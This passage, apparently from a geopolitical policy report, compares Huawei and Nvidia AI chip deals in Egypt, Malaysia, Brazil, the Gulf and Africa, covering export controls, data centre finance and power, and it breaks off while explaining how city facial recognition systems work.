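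Huawei also had too few chips. Matching the 16-bit performance of 35,000 Nvidia chips would take about 105,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, an eighth of all the AI chips it made in 2025. It might have managed this by sending fewer chips to its Chinese customers. Matching the 500,000 chips a year that Washington considered for the UAE would have taken 1.5 million 910Cs, nearly twice Huawei's total output. The poor response to Huawei's much smaller offer in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how Gulf buyers would have treated a serious one, and G42 had already promised to drop Huawei by then.

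American pressure explains why G42 removed hardware it already had, which the quality of American chips alone would not explain. But pressure has not always worked on the UAE. In 2021 American officials wanted the country to remove Huawei from its mobile networks before they would sell it F-35 fighter aircraft. The UAE suspended the talks and kept Huawei. Huawei's network equipment was good and already in service, whereas no Chinese AI chip could replace Nvidia's at the scale the UAE wanted. This suggests that American pressure worked on chips largely because Huawei was weak in AI chips.

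Security ties probably influenced the terms more than the choice of supplier, since the UAE already had close military relations with Washington in 2021. The July rule cites the UAE's help against Iran and its status as a Major Defense Partner as reasons for the new treatment. Trump named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally a day before the chip approvals.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia could each afford 35,000 American chips, which would cost about $1.4 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each. They could have spent the same money on Chinese chips, so wealth does not explain their choice of supplier. The UAE's promise to spend about $1.4 trillion in the United States, which few other buyers could match, explains more because it gave American officials a reason to approve exports that some of them distrusted.

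### What Egypt shares with them

Like the Gulf states, Egypt needs American licences and depends on American weapons. It also has Huawei networks and a Huawei cloud region that it is unlikely to give up. Its planned commercial data centres are smaller than the Gulf's but would also rent Nvidia chips to customers who want Nvidia's software.

Washington cannot rely on Huawei's shortages in the Egyptian government tender as it could with G42, because Huawei can easily supply 2,008 chips. A camera system for the Egyptian police also does not need American companies as tenants. Egypt cannot match the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge, but it could afford the few hundred Nvidia chips that would match Huawei's bid. The tender's military purpose does not necessarily rule out an American sale, since the Emirati armed forces can now receive AI chips without a licence.

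Adeli calls the policy behind the UAE's treatment "negotiated inclusion" and thinks Egypt does not yet fit it. theCUBE Research, citing G42, advises Egypt to demand something in return for siding with Washington. Egypt could offer a bargain like the UAE's, refusing Huawei's AI chips but keeping Huawei in its telephone networks. In exchange it could ask for quick licences and a loan, which would cost the United States little at this scale. Egypt would have to ask before signing with Huawei. G42 had to remove its Chinese hardware to get its deal, and Egypt could hardly afford to buy the same system twice.

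## What happened in Malaysia and Brazil?

Malaysia's government disowned a Huawei AI project two days after a deputy minister announced it. Brazil's government has said publicly that it plans to buy from both Huawei and an American supplier. Neither country is publicly known to have received Huawei's AI chips in any quantity, so both cases are better evidence of how governments behave before a purchase than after one.

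### Three days in May 2025

On Monday 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, spoke at the launch of a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" in Kuala Lumpur. She said Malaysia would be the first country to activate Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units by 2026. DeepSeek would also make one of its models available, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2025). The national news agency, Bernama, reported that Malaysia had already become the first nation outside China to deploy the servers nationally, according to w.media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US*.

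Trump's adviser David Sacks responded on Tuesday by suggesting that the administration had eased Biden-era chip rules "just in time", the Malay Mail (2025) reported. Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei the same day and gave no reason.

On Wednesday the trade ministry called the project a private initiative that was not part of any agreement between governments, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). The ministry promised to comply with export control laws. It reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right to formulate its policies in line with national interests", quoted in The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025).

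### Eight chips and a plan for 3,000

Skyvast, a Malaysian firm, was behind the project, working with Huawei and Leadyo, a Chinese chip-testing company. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reports that the group had invested $100 million in cloud infrastructure and a "Malaysia-China Trusted Data Zone". It had set aside another $60 million for 500 units at first, then 2,000, and 3,000 by the end of 2026.

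News reports didn't make clear whether a "unit" was one chip or a server holding eight. The budget suggests it was one chip, because $60 million for 3,000 units is $20,000 each, about the price of one Ascend chip and far too little for a server. The plan was therefore about one and a half times the size of Huawei's later offer to Egypt.

The project had far less than that at launch. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia’s MITI says govt not involved in AI project* reports that Teo said the first cloud ran on eight Ascend chips. The project's server model holds eight, so the "national scale" system was probably one server.

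Huawei's statement that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia seems to contradict even that. Both accounts could be true if Huawei lent the machine or Skyvast got it from someone else. Malaysia might then be one of the unnamed countries that Xu said had received a few chips.

No later installation appears to be publicly known. The trade ministry said only that the government had no part in Skyvast's plan, not that Skyvast had cancelled it, so a private purchase remained possible.

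The only evidence of renewed interest in 2026 is one sentence in a Bloomberg article, carried by The Straits Times in September, which listed Malaysia and Egypt among the foreign markets Huawei was exploring. The article named no Malaysian buyer, chip or quantity, and the sentence may refer to the events of 2025, because it drew on earlier reporting. Huawei now has a better chance of selling chips in Malaysia, because some data centres there serve large Chinese companies and the November rule limits their use of American chips for that work.

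### Pressure, or an announcement without a contract?

The Next Web treats Malaysia as a precedent for Egypt and writes that Malaysia distanced itself after the White House raised concerns. The timing supports this, since Washington had published its warning about Ascend chips only six days before Teo's speech. Teo was also reading from prepared remarks, so she had not simply misspoken, and a government that only wanted to correct a number would not usually need to mention export controls.

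Malaysia had reason to avoid being known as Huawei's first foreign customer. Its data-centre industry depends on Nvidia chips, and in 2023 the Malaysian group YTL had announced a $4.3 billion AI project with Nvidia. In May 2025 the government was also negotiating tariffs with Washington. American officials had been pressing Malaysia to stop companies re-exporting chips to China, according to w.media, and were reportedly preparing special controls on countries they suspected of allowing it.

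However, Sacks publicly argued for easier chip exports, which was hardly a threat. If anyone in Washington made a private demand, it has not become public.

The simpler explanation is that Teo presented a company's business plan as a national programme. Ministers often speak at private launches, and the word "national" would have helped Skyvast's publicity. On this view, her colleagues corrected her statement because it was wrong. The eight chips, the private money and Huawei's denial are all consistent with this explanation.

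American pressure probably explains why Malaysia's government corrected the record so quickly and nervously. The government lost almost nothing by doing so because there was no government contract. Malaysia's retreat is therefore decent evidence that a government exposed to American pressure will avoid public association with Ascend chips, but it isn't evidence that the United States can make a government cancel an order it has signed and partly paid for.

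The retreat also did not protect Malaysia from American controls for long, because the licence rule of November 2026 covers it. By then Malaysia had begun to enforce the controls itself. In June its customs service seized a $13 million chip shipment bound for re-export, The Next Web reports.

### Brazil's two machines

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced Brazil's plan on 20 August 2026, six days before the news about Egypt. Ayres reported for Reuters that the plan totaled about 2.3 billion reais ($444 million) and quoted the government's reason for it: "The strategy is not to depend on a single company, technology or country."

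For its two proposed AI supercomputers, Brazil has a planned partnership with two Chinese companies and a suspended tender that officials expect Nvidia to win. Reports that it is already building them are premature.

| | Chinese project | "American" machine |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Rio de Janeiro | Macaíba, Rio Grande do Norte |
| Public body | National education and research network (RNP) | National scientific computing laboratory (LNCC) |
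| Supplier | Huawei and iFlytek | None chosen |
| Chips | No model or number published | Any that meet the terms |
| Money | R$1.276 billion ($246 million) over five years | R$959 million ($185 million) |
| Main purpose | Language models in Portuguese | Training and running models for researchers, government and companies |
| Stage | Due to start in July 2027 | Tender suspended on 29 October |

In Brazil, Huawei has the same partner as in the Egyptian bid, but the work is different. LatinNews' *Brazil's gov't to invest in supercomputer project* (2026) relays a report in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* that the project aims to build a language model for Portuguese and Spanish. According to Vilela (2026), in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, the money also pays for technology transfer, joint research, training and a "sovereign" set of software.

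It is unclear what will happen in July 2027. Vilela says operations will begin that month, while Ayres says the cooperation agreement will start then. If Ayres is right, Brazil might not have working Huawei chips until 2028. It is a safe inference that the chips will be Ascends, since Huawei has no other chip for training large models.

### An open tender that favours Nvidia

The rules for the second machine don't require an American supplier. FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026), the terms issued by the foundation buying for the laboratory, accepts "GPUs, NPUs, etc.", and Huawei calls its Ascend chips NPUs. The terms add "or equivalent" where they name Nvidia's software.

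The power limit puts Huawei at a disadvantage that the wording does not. The machine, including storage and networking, may draw at most 3 megawatts. Using the figures given earlier, that is enough for roughly 1,200 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, together rated at 21,000 petaflops at FP8. The same power would run 30 of Huawei's cabinets, with nothing left for storage, and their 1,920 chips would reach about 1,760 petaflops. The original scoring gave 60 per cent of the technical mark to speed in standard tests, with each bidder measured against the best one, and another 10 per cent to energy efficiency. A Huawei bid would earn only a small part of those marks. AMD would have a better chance, and if it won, Brazil would still get an American machine.

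The government's target of 7,200 petaflops leads to the same conclusion. About 410 Rubins could reach it at FP8, while 3 megawatts of Huawei cabinets would provide less than half of it even at FP4. Officials compare the target with the 27 petaflops of Brazil's fastest public machine, Santos Dumont, but the 27 apparently refers to the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing. BeBeez reports that one part of Santos Dumont has 62 units with four Nvidia H100s each. Those 248 chips alone are rated at about 490 petaflops at FP8, so the new machine would be about 15 times as powerful for AI work, not 270 times as the officials' comparison implies.

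Brazil's science minister, Luciana Santos, says the computer will be among the world's ten most powerful, but its 3-megawatt power limit will keep it far below that rank. Japan's national project is to have more than 20 times as many Rubin chips as the Brazilian site could power.

The tender has also run late. The foundation postponed the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November, then cancelled that session. Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, reports that bidders will get a new period of 35 working days once new terms are published, which pushes the choice of supplier into 2027. The winner may then take up to 520 days to deliver. In August the government expected the machine to be running by the end of 2027, but 2028 or 2029 now looks more likely.

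Queiroz blames the delay in Brazil's supercomputer purchase more on the tender documents than on politics. An erratum gave domestic production 20 per cent of the final mark, cut the weight of price from 30 per cent to 10, and left contradictions in the scoring and guarantees. The rules also ban consortia, as he noted in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (2026), so a joint bid like the one the State Department wanted for Egypt would have been ineligible.

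### What it costs to buy from both

Brazil first planned a single supercomputer, and an April 2025 budget on the government portal gov.br gave it 1.8 billion reais. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower* says the government rewrote its national AI plan to buy one from the United States and one from China instead. The American machine will now get just over half the original budget.

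The Next Web's *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (2026) points to the usual drawbacks of buying from two suppliers: duplicated software and staff, and no way to pool the machines. In return, Brazil gains some protection if either supplier fails or either government changes its rules.

That protection looked more useful within three months. The November licence rule will probably require the winner of the tender to get Washington's permission to deliver, because the exemption for American companies would not cover a Brazilian public laboratory. Nothing published links the rule to the Huawei project.

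Brazil has also tried to limit its dependence through the contract. The terms for the American machine disqualify any supplier whose system cannot export trained models in ONNX or a similar open format, and the supplier must prove this by running an exported model on outside equipment. At least half of the staff training must cover skills that work on any maker's hardware. The supplier may not send data out or install updates remotely without permission, and Brazil withholds a third of the payment until a year after final acceptance. Such terms would help a ministry that had to move its assistant from CANN to CUDA. It is not publicly known whether Huawei has accepted anything similar in Rio.

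Brazil has long distrusted both powers. Brookings' *An unexpected opening for US-Brazil tech cooperation* traces part of this distrust to the 2013 revelation that American intelligence had spied on President Dilma Rousseff, and adds that Brazil does not want to replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China. Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, Celso Amorim, said in June 2026 that technology "multiplies power, asymmetries and is never neutral", according to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026).

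No American objection to the Huawei project is publicly known. Washington may have complained in private, and Brazil has not said whether it consulted American officials. Those officials may see little urgency because Huawei has not delivered anything. The United States had also recently put extra tariffs on Brazilian goods for other reasons, which made the threat of tariffs somewhat less effective.

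### Egypt beside Malaysia and Brazil

| | Malaysia, 2025 | Brazil, 2026 | Egypt, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Private company | Public research bodies | The state, through an unnamed body |
| Use | Commercial cloud with a DeepSeek model | Language models, research, public services | Surveillance, military and public services |
| American AI chips already there | Many, in commercial data centres | Some, including public research machines | Few known, with more planned |
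| What Washington could withhold | Chip licences, tariff relief | Chip licences since November, tariff relief | Chip licences, military aid |
| Financing | $60 million of private money for chips | National science fund, paid in stages | Not public |

The American warning about Ascend chips applies equally to all three countries. They differ more in what else they want from Washington, and in that respect Egypt resembles Malaysia, given its planned Nvidia data centres and its military aid.

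Egypt's finances differ from those of Brazil, which is paying with grants from its own science fund. theCUBE Research puts Egypt's external debt above $165 billion and reports that Cairo has doubled its currency swap line with China, which gives it access to yuan. It concludes that an American bid in dollars would need cheap finance to compete. That is plausible for a large project but less so for one this small.

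If Egypt follows Malaysia, it will drop Huawei quietly before signing anything. It would have no statement to retract, because it has never publicly endorsed the bid. The silence since August fits this, though it fits a secret military purchase equally well. Egypt would find it harder than Malaysia to say the project wasn't the government's, because the state issued the tender.

Brazil's example makes it more plausible that Egypt will split its purchases, with Huawei chips in the government system and Nvidia chips in the commercial data centres. Brazil's tender had published terms, a budget and the president's backing, yet it still missed two opening dates in a month, so three months without an award in Egypt is weak evidence that Huawei has lost. But Brazil is a less reliable guide to how Washington would react, because a language model for Portuguese speakers is easier to defend than a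 camera system tied to a population database.

Egypt seems somewhat more likely to follow Brazil's pattern than Malaysia's, mainly because it has a real tender and a long habit of buying arms and infrastructure from rival powers. Two cases cannot support much more confidence than that. They show that a government can back away from Huawei with little harm to itself, as Malaysia did, or announce a purchase from both sides without an immediate public penalty, as Brazil did. They do not show how often either happens, since quiet refusals and sales rarely reach the news. Malaysia also backed away at a time when Huawei was offering only older chips abroad.

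If Huawei installed Ascend chips in Rio, Washington would have to decide whether to enforce its warning against a large democracy's research network. That would be a more useful test, but it cannot happen before mid-2027 on the present schedule, and Egypt may well have chosen a supplier by then.

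## What are the two sides offering in the rest of Africa?

Elsewhere in Africa, American AI chips are arriving mainly through private companies, few of them American. China offers networks, loans and cloud services, but few or no AI chips. The best-known American project, a Microsoft data centre in Kenya, stalled after the government would not guarantee payment for it. South Africa has made more progress, with one data centre in Cape Town running about 2,000 Nvidia chips. Together, these chips have roughly twice the computing power Huawei offered Egypt.

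### A billion dollars in Kenya

President William Ruto announced the Kenyan project in May 2024, during a state visit to Washington. Microsoft and G42 planned to spend $1 billion on a data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 100 kilometres from Nairobi, and sell cloud services from it to government and business. According to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), the Biden administration orchestrated the deal when it wanted to counter Chinese influence in East Africa. G42 had recently promised to give up its Chinese hardware, so the project also showed what a company could gain by switching to the US side.

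Construction had not begun by September 2025. Kenya's technology ministry had asked the Treasury for money that year, but the Treasury had not approved the request. By August 2025 the data centre was clearly going to miss its May 2026 opening date.

In a speech around the end of April 2026, Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, saying he had learned that "one data centre requires 1,000 megawatts, and Kenya has 3,000 megawatts", as quoted in Tech Labari's *Kenya’s $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls*. He said that switching it on would mean cutting off half the country. His estimate is close, since Kenya's peak demand was only about 2,300 megawatts in early 2025.

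But $1 billion would not buy a 1,000-megawatt data centre. At Epoch AI's rate of $44 million per megawatt, it would pay for about 23 megawatts of AI computing. If it covered only the buildings and power equipment, it might pay for 70. Either would be less than 3 per cent of Kenya's generating capacity. The gigawatt presumably refers to the full site, since PC Gamer's *We would need to shut off power for half the country* describes the $1 billion as the cost of the first phase. Ruto also had a reason to emphasise how much power the data centre would need, because he faces an election in 2027 and was using the project to justify raising $38 billion for energy and other large projects.

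Money explains the delay better. *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) relays an account from Bloomberg's unnamed sources that Microsoft and G42 wanted the government to guarantee payments for capacity, and that the talks broke down when it could not. Under such a guarantee, a customer pays for an agreed amount of computing each year even if it uses less. Kenya already buys electricity from private power stations on similar terms, and those contracts are unpopular because the public pays for power it does not need, so the Treasury's caution is understandable.

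Neither company is known to have cancelled the project, although some accounts say it has failed. John Tanui, the senior civil servant in Kenya's information ministry, said the plans were "not failed or withdrawn" and that the size of the data centre still required "some structuring". Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might build something smaller. In September 2026 Microsoft put Angela Nganga, whose background is in government relations, in charge of its East African business. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described Olkaria in its headline as the company's "most stalled" African project. The project is best described as stalled, although a first phase on the original terms looks unlikely.

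Smaller projects in Kenya have gone ahead. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the mobile operator Airtel Africa, started building a 44-megawatt data centre at Tatu City, near Nairobi, in September 2025. The American company Digital Realty is investing $80 million in another in Nairobi (Bwire, 2026, *Digital Realty Invests $80 Million in Nairobi Data Center*). Kenya can evidently supply tens of megawatts, though not very reliably. Khusoko cites the energy regulator's finding that customers lost power for an average of 8.8 hours a month in the second half of 2023, against a target of 5. A data centre has to pay for batteries and generators to cover these outages. The Greek company Amaco Energy Group has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would use its own power supply instead of the grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*).

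### Cassava's chips in Cape Town

Cassava Technologies, the company behind the planned Nvidia site in Egypt, has its only known large AI installation in Cape Town. The best evidence of its size is TOP500 (2026), a ranking of supercomputers. In June 2026 the Cape Town system ranked 36th in the world, with a measured speed of 77.79 petaflops in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use. The ranking lists 285,696 cores, including 132 for each Nvidia H200 chip. A server with eight of those chips and two 48-core processors has 1,152 cores, so the total equals exactly 248 such servers, or 1,984 AI chips.

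That agrees with the "more than 2,000" that Boyd Chislett, who runs Cassava's data-centre business, gave in November (Bannier (2026), *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). It is well below the company's earlier figures. In 2025 Cassava promised 3,000 chips in South Africa by that June and 12,000 across five countries within three to four years, at a cost of up to $720 million (TechCentral (2025)). In November 2025 its founder, the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, told a conference that it had acquired all 12,000 (Mzekandaba (2025), *Cassava’s Cape-based AI factory makes headway*). He probably meant that Cassava had agreed to buy them, because a year later the company was looking for the money.

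Cassava wants to raise up to $1 billion from investors in the United States and the Middle East, mostly for Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). TechCentral puts the price at $45,000 to $60,000 per chip, so the full sum would buy about 17,000 to 22,000 chips. Cassava now talks of having 40,000 by 2030, which would need more than 100 megawatts of power. Ziaad Suleman, who heads Cassava in South Africa, calls this an aspiration that depends on customers. The company's next step is an "AI factory" in Johannesburg, where it has room for 20 megawatts.

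Cassava seems to have plenty of customers so far. One of its executives told Bannier that its AI factories filled up sooner than expected. The company aims its service at universities, start-ups, businesses and governments, and it has agreed to give computing time to organisations that the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) supports in eight countries, including Nigeria and Ethiopia. But Cassava has not publicly named its largest customers. It can also sell spare capacity to Nvidia's cloud clients anywhere in the world, so its Cape Town data centre could be full even if African demand were weak.

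Cassava had announced no prices by December 2025, according to Brainstorm's *Bringing AI to Africa* (2025), and no price list appears to have become public since. In October 2026 the company added Nvidia's Nemotron models to a service that lets businesses use AI models running on its own chips, with what it calls "flexible token offerings" (Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*).

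Many potential users could afford very little computing power. Brainstorm cites a survey by Zindi, a network of 11,000 African data scientists. Only 1 per cent had AI chips on their own premises, and another 4 per cent could pay up to about $1,000 a month to use them in the cloud. The rest worked on laptops or used Google's online service.

Cassava has competitors in South Africa. ITWeb reports that the technology group Altron opened an AI factory, developed with Nvidia, in October 2025. On 26 August 2026, the day Bloomberg reported Huawei's bid to Egypt, the South African provider Stratos Lab and two partners announced a system of more than 400 B300 chips. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) gives the system's speed as 7.2 exaflops, or 7,200 petaflops. This seems to be the "sparse" rating at FP4, which overstates the chips' speed by about a third. Still,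 at 16-bit precision, 400 B300s would almost match the speed of Huawei's whole offer to Egypt. The three companies are little known and assembled the order without any publicly known diplomacy.

### An African company with American chips

Cassava is hard to place on either side. The group is African, and its owners include development funds from Britain, Finland and the African Export-Import Bank. They also include Google, the US government's development finance agency and, since October 2025, Nvidia (Cassava Technologies (2025)). The American agency, Google and the Finnish fund together invested $90 million in equity in 2024, according to Launch Base Africa's *Nvidia joins Google in backing Cassava's African supercomputing play* (2025).

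American officials can fairly count Cassava's data centres as a success, since Nvidia sells the chips and African programmers learn CUDA. But a ministry that rents computing from Cassava, which it may think of as an African supplier, does not have to sign anything with Washington, turn down a Chinese offer or replace its Huawei phone network. If one group in Africa can buy American chips and rent out their computing power in small amounts, the choice between the American and Chinese packages matters less to most customers than it did to the Egyptian officials who issued the tender.

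The export rules are less of an obstacle for Cassava in Cape Town than they will be in Egypt. South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco are outside the country groups that have needed a licence for AI chips since 2023, and the November 2026 rule did not add them. Cassava would still need a licence to rent out a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

Much of the money comes from the Gulf. G42 was to help build Olkaria, and Cassava is talking to Middle Eastern investors. An investor from the UAE is also the partner in a data-centre venture of MTN, the continent's biggest mobile operator. Popa suggests that Gulf investors may see Africa as a way to spread their risk after the attacks on data centres at home. Abu Dhabi's companies now help bring American chips to countries where American investors have been reluctant to invest.

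### Morocco's 500 megawatts

In Morocco, both sides presented their products at the same trade fair in April 2026. Only the American side came away with an agreement.

Nexus Core Systems, a London company, signed a memorandum of understanding with two Moroccan ministries and the country's investment agency for an AI data centre with Nvidia chips (Middle East AI News, *Nexus Core Systems signs Morocco AI factory MoU*, 2026). The American ambassador, quoted by Morocco World News (2026), praised a 500-megawatt project "powered by American technology from Nvidia". The other partners include Naver, a South Korean internet company.

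The first two phases are much smaller. Developing Telecoms reports that Nexus plans 16 megawatts at Nouaceur, near Casablanca, for 5 billion dirhams and another 20 megawatts in northern Morocco for 7 billion. The total is about $1.28 billion, or $36 million per megawatt, which is close enough to Epoch AI's $44 million to suggest that the total includes the chips. At that rate, all 500 megawatts would cost about $18 billion, so the announced money covers about 7 per cent of the full capacity.

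The timetable has also slipped. In June 2025 the partners promised more than 40 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, according to Energetica India's *Global Consortium Plans Renewable-Powered AI Hub in Morocco, Backed by TAQA* (2025). They now plan to build both phases in 2027. Techsoma reports that they have land and a power contract with TAQA Morocco, a subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's state energy company. Nexus says the power will be entirely renewable, though most of TAQA Morocco's current output comes from a coal-fired station at Jorf Lasfar. Nvidia confirmed in September that Morocco was part of two of its African projects, including this one (Whitehead, *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects*, 2026).

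Morocco World News reports that Huawei showed AI tools for industries such as banking and public administration at the fair. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Morocco pushes vertical AI for government and defense* (2026) adds that the company also promoted systems for national security and surveillance. The pitch resembles the one in Egypt, but a trade fair stand is much weaker evidence than a bid that specifies a number of chips. theCUBE Research lists Morocco and Nigeria among the countries considering deals like Egypt's, but doesn't say how it knows.

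### Nigeria and Ethiopia

The available evidence from Nigeria and Ethiopia is more about networks than AI chips. MTN plans an AI-ready site in Nigeria with its Emirati partner, and Cassava, which already has a data centre there, names the country as a likely place for a later AI factory. China's best-documented offer dates from 2018, when a Chinese state bank agreed to lend Nigeria $328 million for a national fibre network that Huawei would build. Power is a serious problem for anyone building in Nigeria, since the grid usually delivers only 4,000 to 5,000 megawatts to more than 200 million people.

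Ethiopia has a large new source of electricity but is short of foreign currency to buy data-centre equipment. The dam it inaugurated on the Blue Nile in September 2025 is rated at 5,150 megawatts, enough on paper for dozens of large data centres. Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE built most of the state telecoms operator's network with Chinese credit. In 2021 the US development finance agency offered up to $500 million to a group led by Kenya's Safaricom that was bidding for a mobile licence, on condition that none of the money be spent on Huawei or ZTE equipment. The group won the licence, but the condition covered only the American money, so the group could still buy Chinese equipment with other funds.

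| Project | Planned size | Power | Money | Furthest step known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, Kenya | Up to about 1,000 MW | Geothermal | $1 billion for the first phase | Stalled over payment guarantees |
| Cassava, Cape Town | 3,000 chips | Not stated | Part of a plan costing up to $720 million | About 2,000 chips running, at full capacity |
| Cassava, Johannesburg | 20 MW | Not stated | Cassava is seeking up to $1 billion for all its sites | Space available |
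| Nexus, Morocco | 36 MW, later 500 | TAQA, described as renewable | $1.28 billion | Memorandum, land and power contract |
| MTN, Nigeria | Not stated | Not stated | Emirati partner | Plan |

### What China already supplies

China's strongest position is in telecoms. Huawei accounts for about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks, by a common estimate. It has also run a cloud region in Johannesburg since 2019, and Alibaba reaches South African customers through a local company, BCX. American cloud companies are at least as active. Microsoft announced another $329 million for South Africa in April 2026. Alao's *Oracle launches first hyperscale public cloud region in Morocco* reports that Oracle has opened a cloud region in Casablanca.

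Chinese equipment often comes with loans. In 2019, for instance, Kenya agreed to have Huawei build a government data centre and city systems at Konza, outside Nairobi, for about $170 million on concessional credit. Analysts cited by theCUBE Research thought that state credit for Huawei's customers let the company undercut rivals by around 30 per cent.

Huawei also hires and trains local workers. It opened its first Moroccan office in 2002, and by 2022 it said it had created 8,000 local jobs and was training Moroccans in AI and programming, according to *Huawei Vows to Support Digital Transformation in Morocco* (Anouar, 2022). These workers and trainees could help Huawei install a cluster, but few of them will have used CANN.

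None of this requires Ascend chips, because telephone networks and ordinary government data centres run on conventional processors. Huawei says it has delivered more than 130 AI data-centre projects worldwide and can build one in four to six months (Techzine's *Huawei gets deeper into AI data centers with computing platform service* (2026)). That count presumably includes many in China, and the work covers buildings, cooling and cabling as well as chips. No Ascend installation is publicly known in these five countries, but a small one could easily exist, since Xu said Huawei had supplied a few countries but did not name them.

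### The yearly bill for 20 megawatts

Morocco's second phase gives a price for a 20-megawatt AI data centre, about $750 million. If the split is similar to Epoch AI's, the chips and other computing hardware account for roughly $510 million and the building and power equipment for $240 million. The hardware will need replacing after about five years, while the building might last 20. The yearly payment on a loan is

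payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where P is the sum borrowed, r the interest rate and n the number of years. At 10 per cent interest, the hardware costs $135 million a year and the building $28 million.

Cooling adds perhaps 30 per cent to the electricity use, so the site draws 26 megawatts, or 228 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load. At an assumed price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $23 million a year. That is only an eighth of the total annual cost of about $186 million, which excludes staff and repairs.

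The interest rate matters more than the electricity price. At 5 per cent the loan payments fall to $137 million, and at 15 per cent they rise to $190 million. The $53 million difference is more than twice the electricity bill, so a poor country with cheap geothermal or hydroelectric power can lose its whole advantage by borrowing at a higher rate. A low-interest loan from Washington or Beijing is therefore worth more to the buyer than a discount on power.

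Kenya's government, which collects somewhat more than $20 billion a year, would spend nearly 1 per cent of its revenue on this one site. A government that collects $2 billion would spend 9 per cent. Most of the money would have to be in dollars. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* puts the cost of one AI chip at 75 per cent of Kenya's annual output per person, but that implies a price below $2,000. At Cassava's prices, a chip costs at least 20 times Kenya's annual output per person.

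A private owner would have to find customers instead. At the density of Nvidia's own design, 26 megawatts could run about 10,000 chips, and each would have to earn about $2 an hour, day and night. If the 4 per cent of Zindi's members who can pay for cloud chips all spent their $1,000 a month there, they would provide about 3 per cent of that income. Banks, phone companies, governments or foreign customers would have to provide the rest. This would help explain why Microsoft and G42 wanted a guarantee before they built anything in Kenya.

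On the same assumptions, 2 megawatts would cost about $19 million a year, which many more governments could pay. Some experts drew this lesson from Olkaria, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Two megawatts is also close to the size of the training cloud that Huawei offered Egypt.

### Which shortage decides?

Finance has decided more of these cases than access to chips or electricity has. US licensing rules did not block the projects in Kenya or South Africa. Cassava got about 2,000 Nvidia chips, though later than planned, and now needs money to buy more. Kenya had enough electricity for a first phase but no customer willing to commit to paying.

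Power becomes the deciding factor for larger projects. Few African grids could easily supply a gigawatt, and even tens of megawatts would be difficult in much of Nigeria. But developers with money can often get around a weak grid. The University of Cape Town's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories* describes how South African data-centre companies have paid for large solar farms and send the electricity to their sites over the national network. One company, Teraco, built a 120-megawatt farm in the Free State.

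The shortage of chips matters more to Huawei. A Chinese bank could lend an African government the money for a 20-megawatt site, but filling it would take about 12,800 Ascend 950DTs, or 4 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Huawei might do that once as a showcase. Ten such sites would take 40 per cent of the year's 950DTs from Chinese customers already waiting for them.

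## Does the choice of supplier change surveillance and control of data?

Choosing an American supplier over Huawei might change which foreign officials can read Egypt's data or interrupt its service. Egyptian police could probably watch people in much the same way with either supplier, because an American company has already developed a similar camera system for the country's new capital.

### From a street camera to a name

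Suppose a man parks at a junction in Cairo and walks past a camera. Huawei and iFlytek have not published their design, but systems of the kind they offered usually work like this:

1. The camera films the street, compresses the video and sends it to a control centre.
2. A detection model finds the faces, vehicles and number plates in each picture.
3. A recognition model turns the man's face into a template, a list of a few hundred numbers that comes out nearly the same for any clear photo of him. Another model reads his number plate as text.
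4. The system compares his template with templates made earlier from the photos in the national population database. It looks up the plate in a vehicle register.
5. If a match scores high enough, the man's name and position appear on the control room's map, alongside other cameras and police units.

The detection and recognition models need AI chips, and matching a face against millions of others runs best on them. Ordinary processors can handle the video network, the plate lookup and the map. The stored results may matter more than any single match. The researcher Heidi Swart told ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, that such records can accurately map a person's movements over time (*Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans’ Freedoms*, 2026).

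Huawei's order would be small for training models but ample for this work. Marzouk and Podstawa (2026), in *The Smart, the Artificial and the Authoritarian*, report that Egypt's new capital is to have 28,000 cameras. If a detection model checks five pictures a second from each and needs 100 billion operations per picture, the whole network needs

28,000 × 5 × 10¹¹ = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second,

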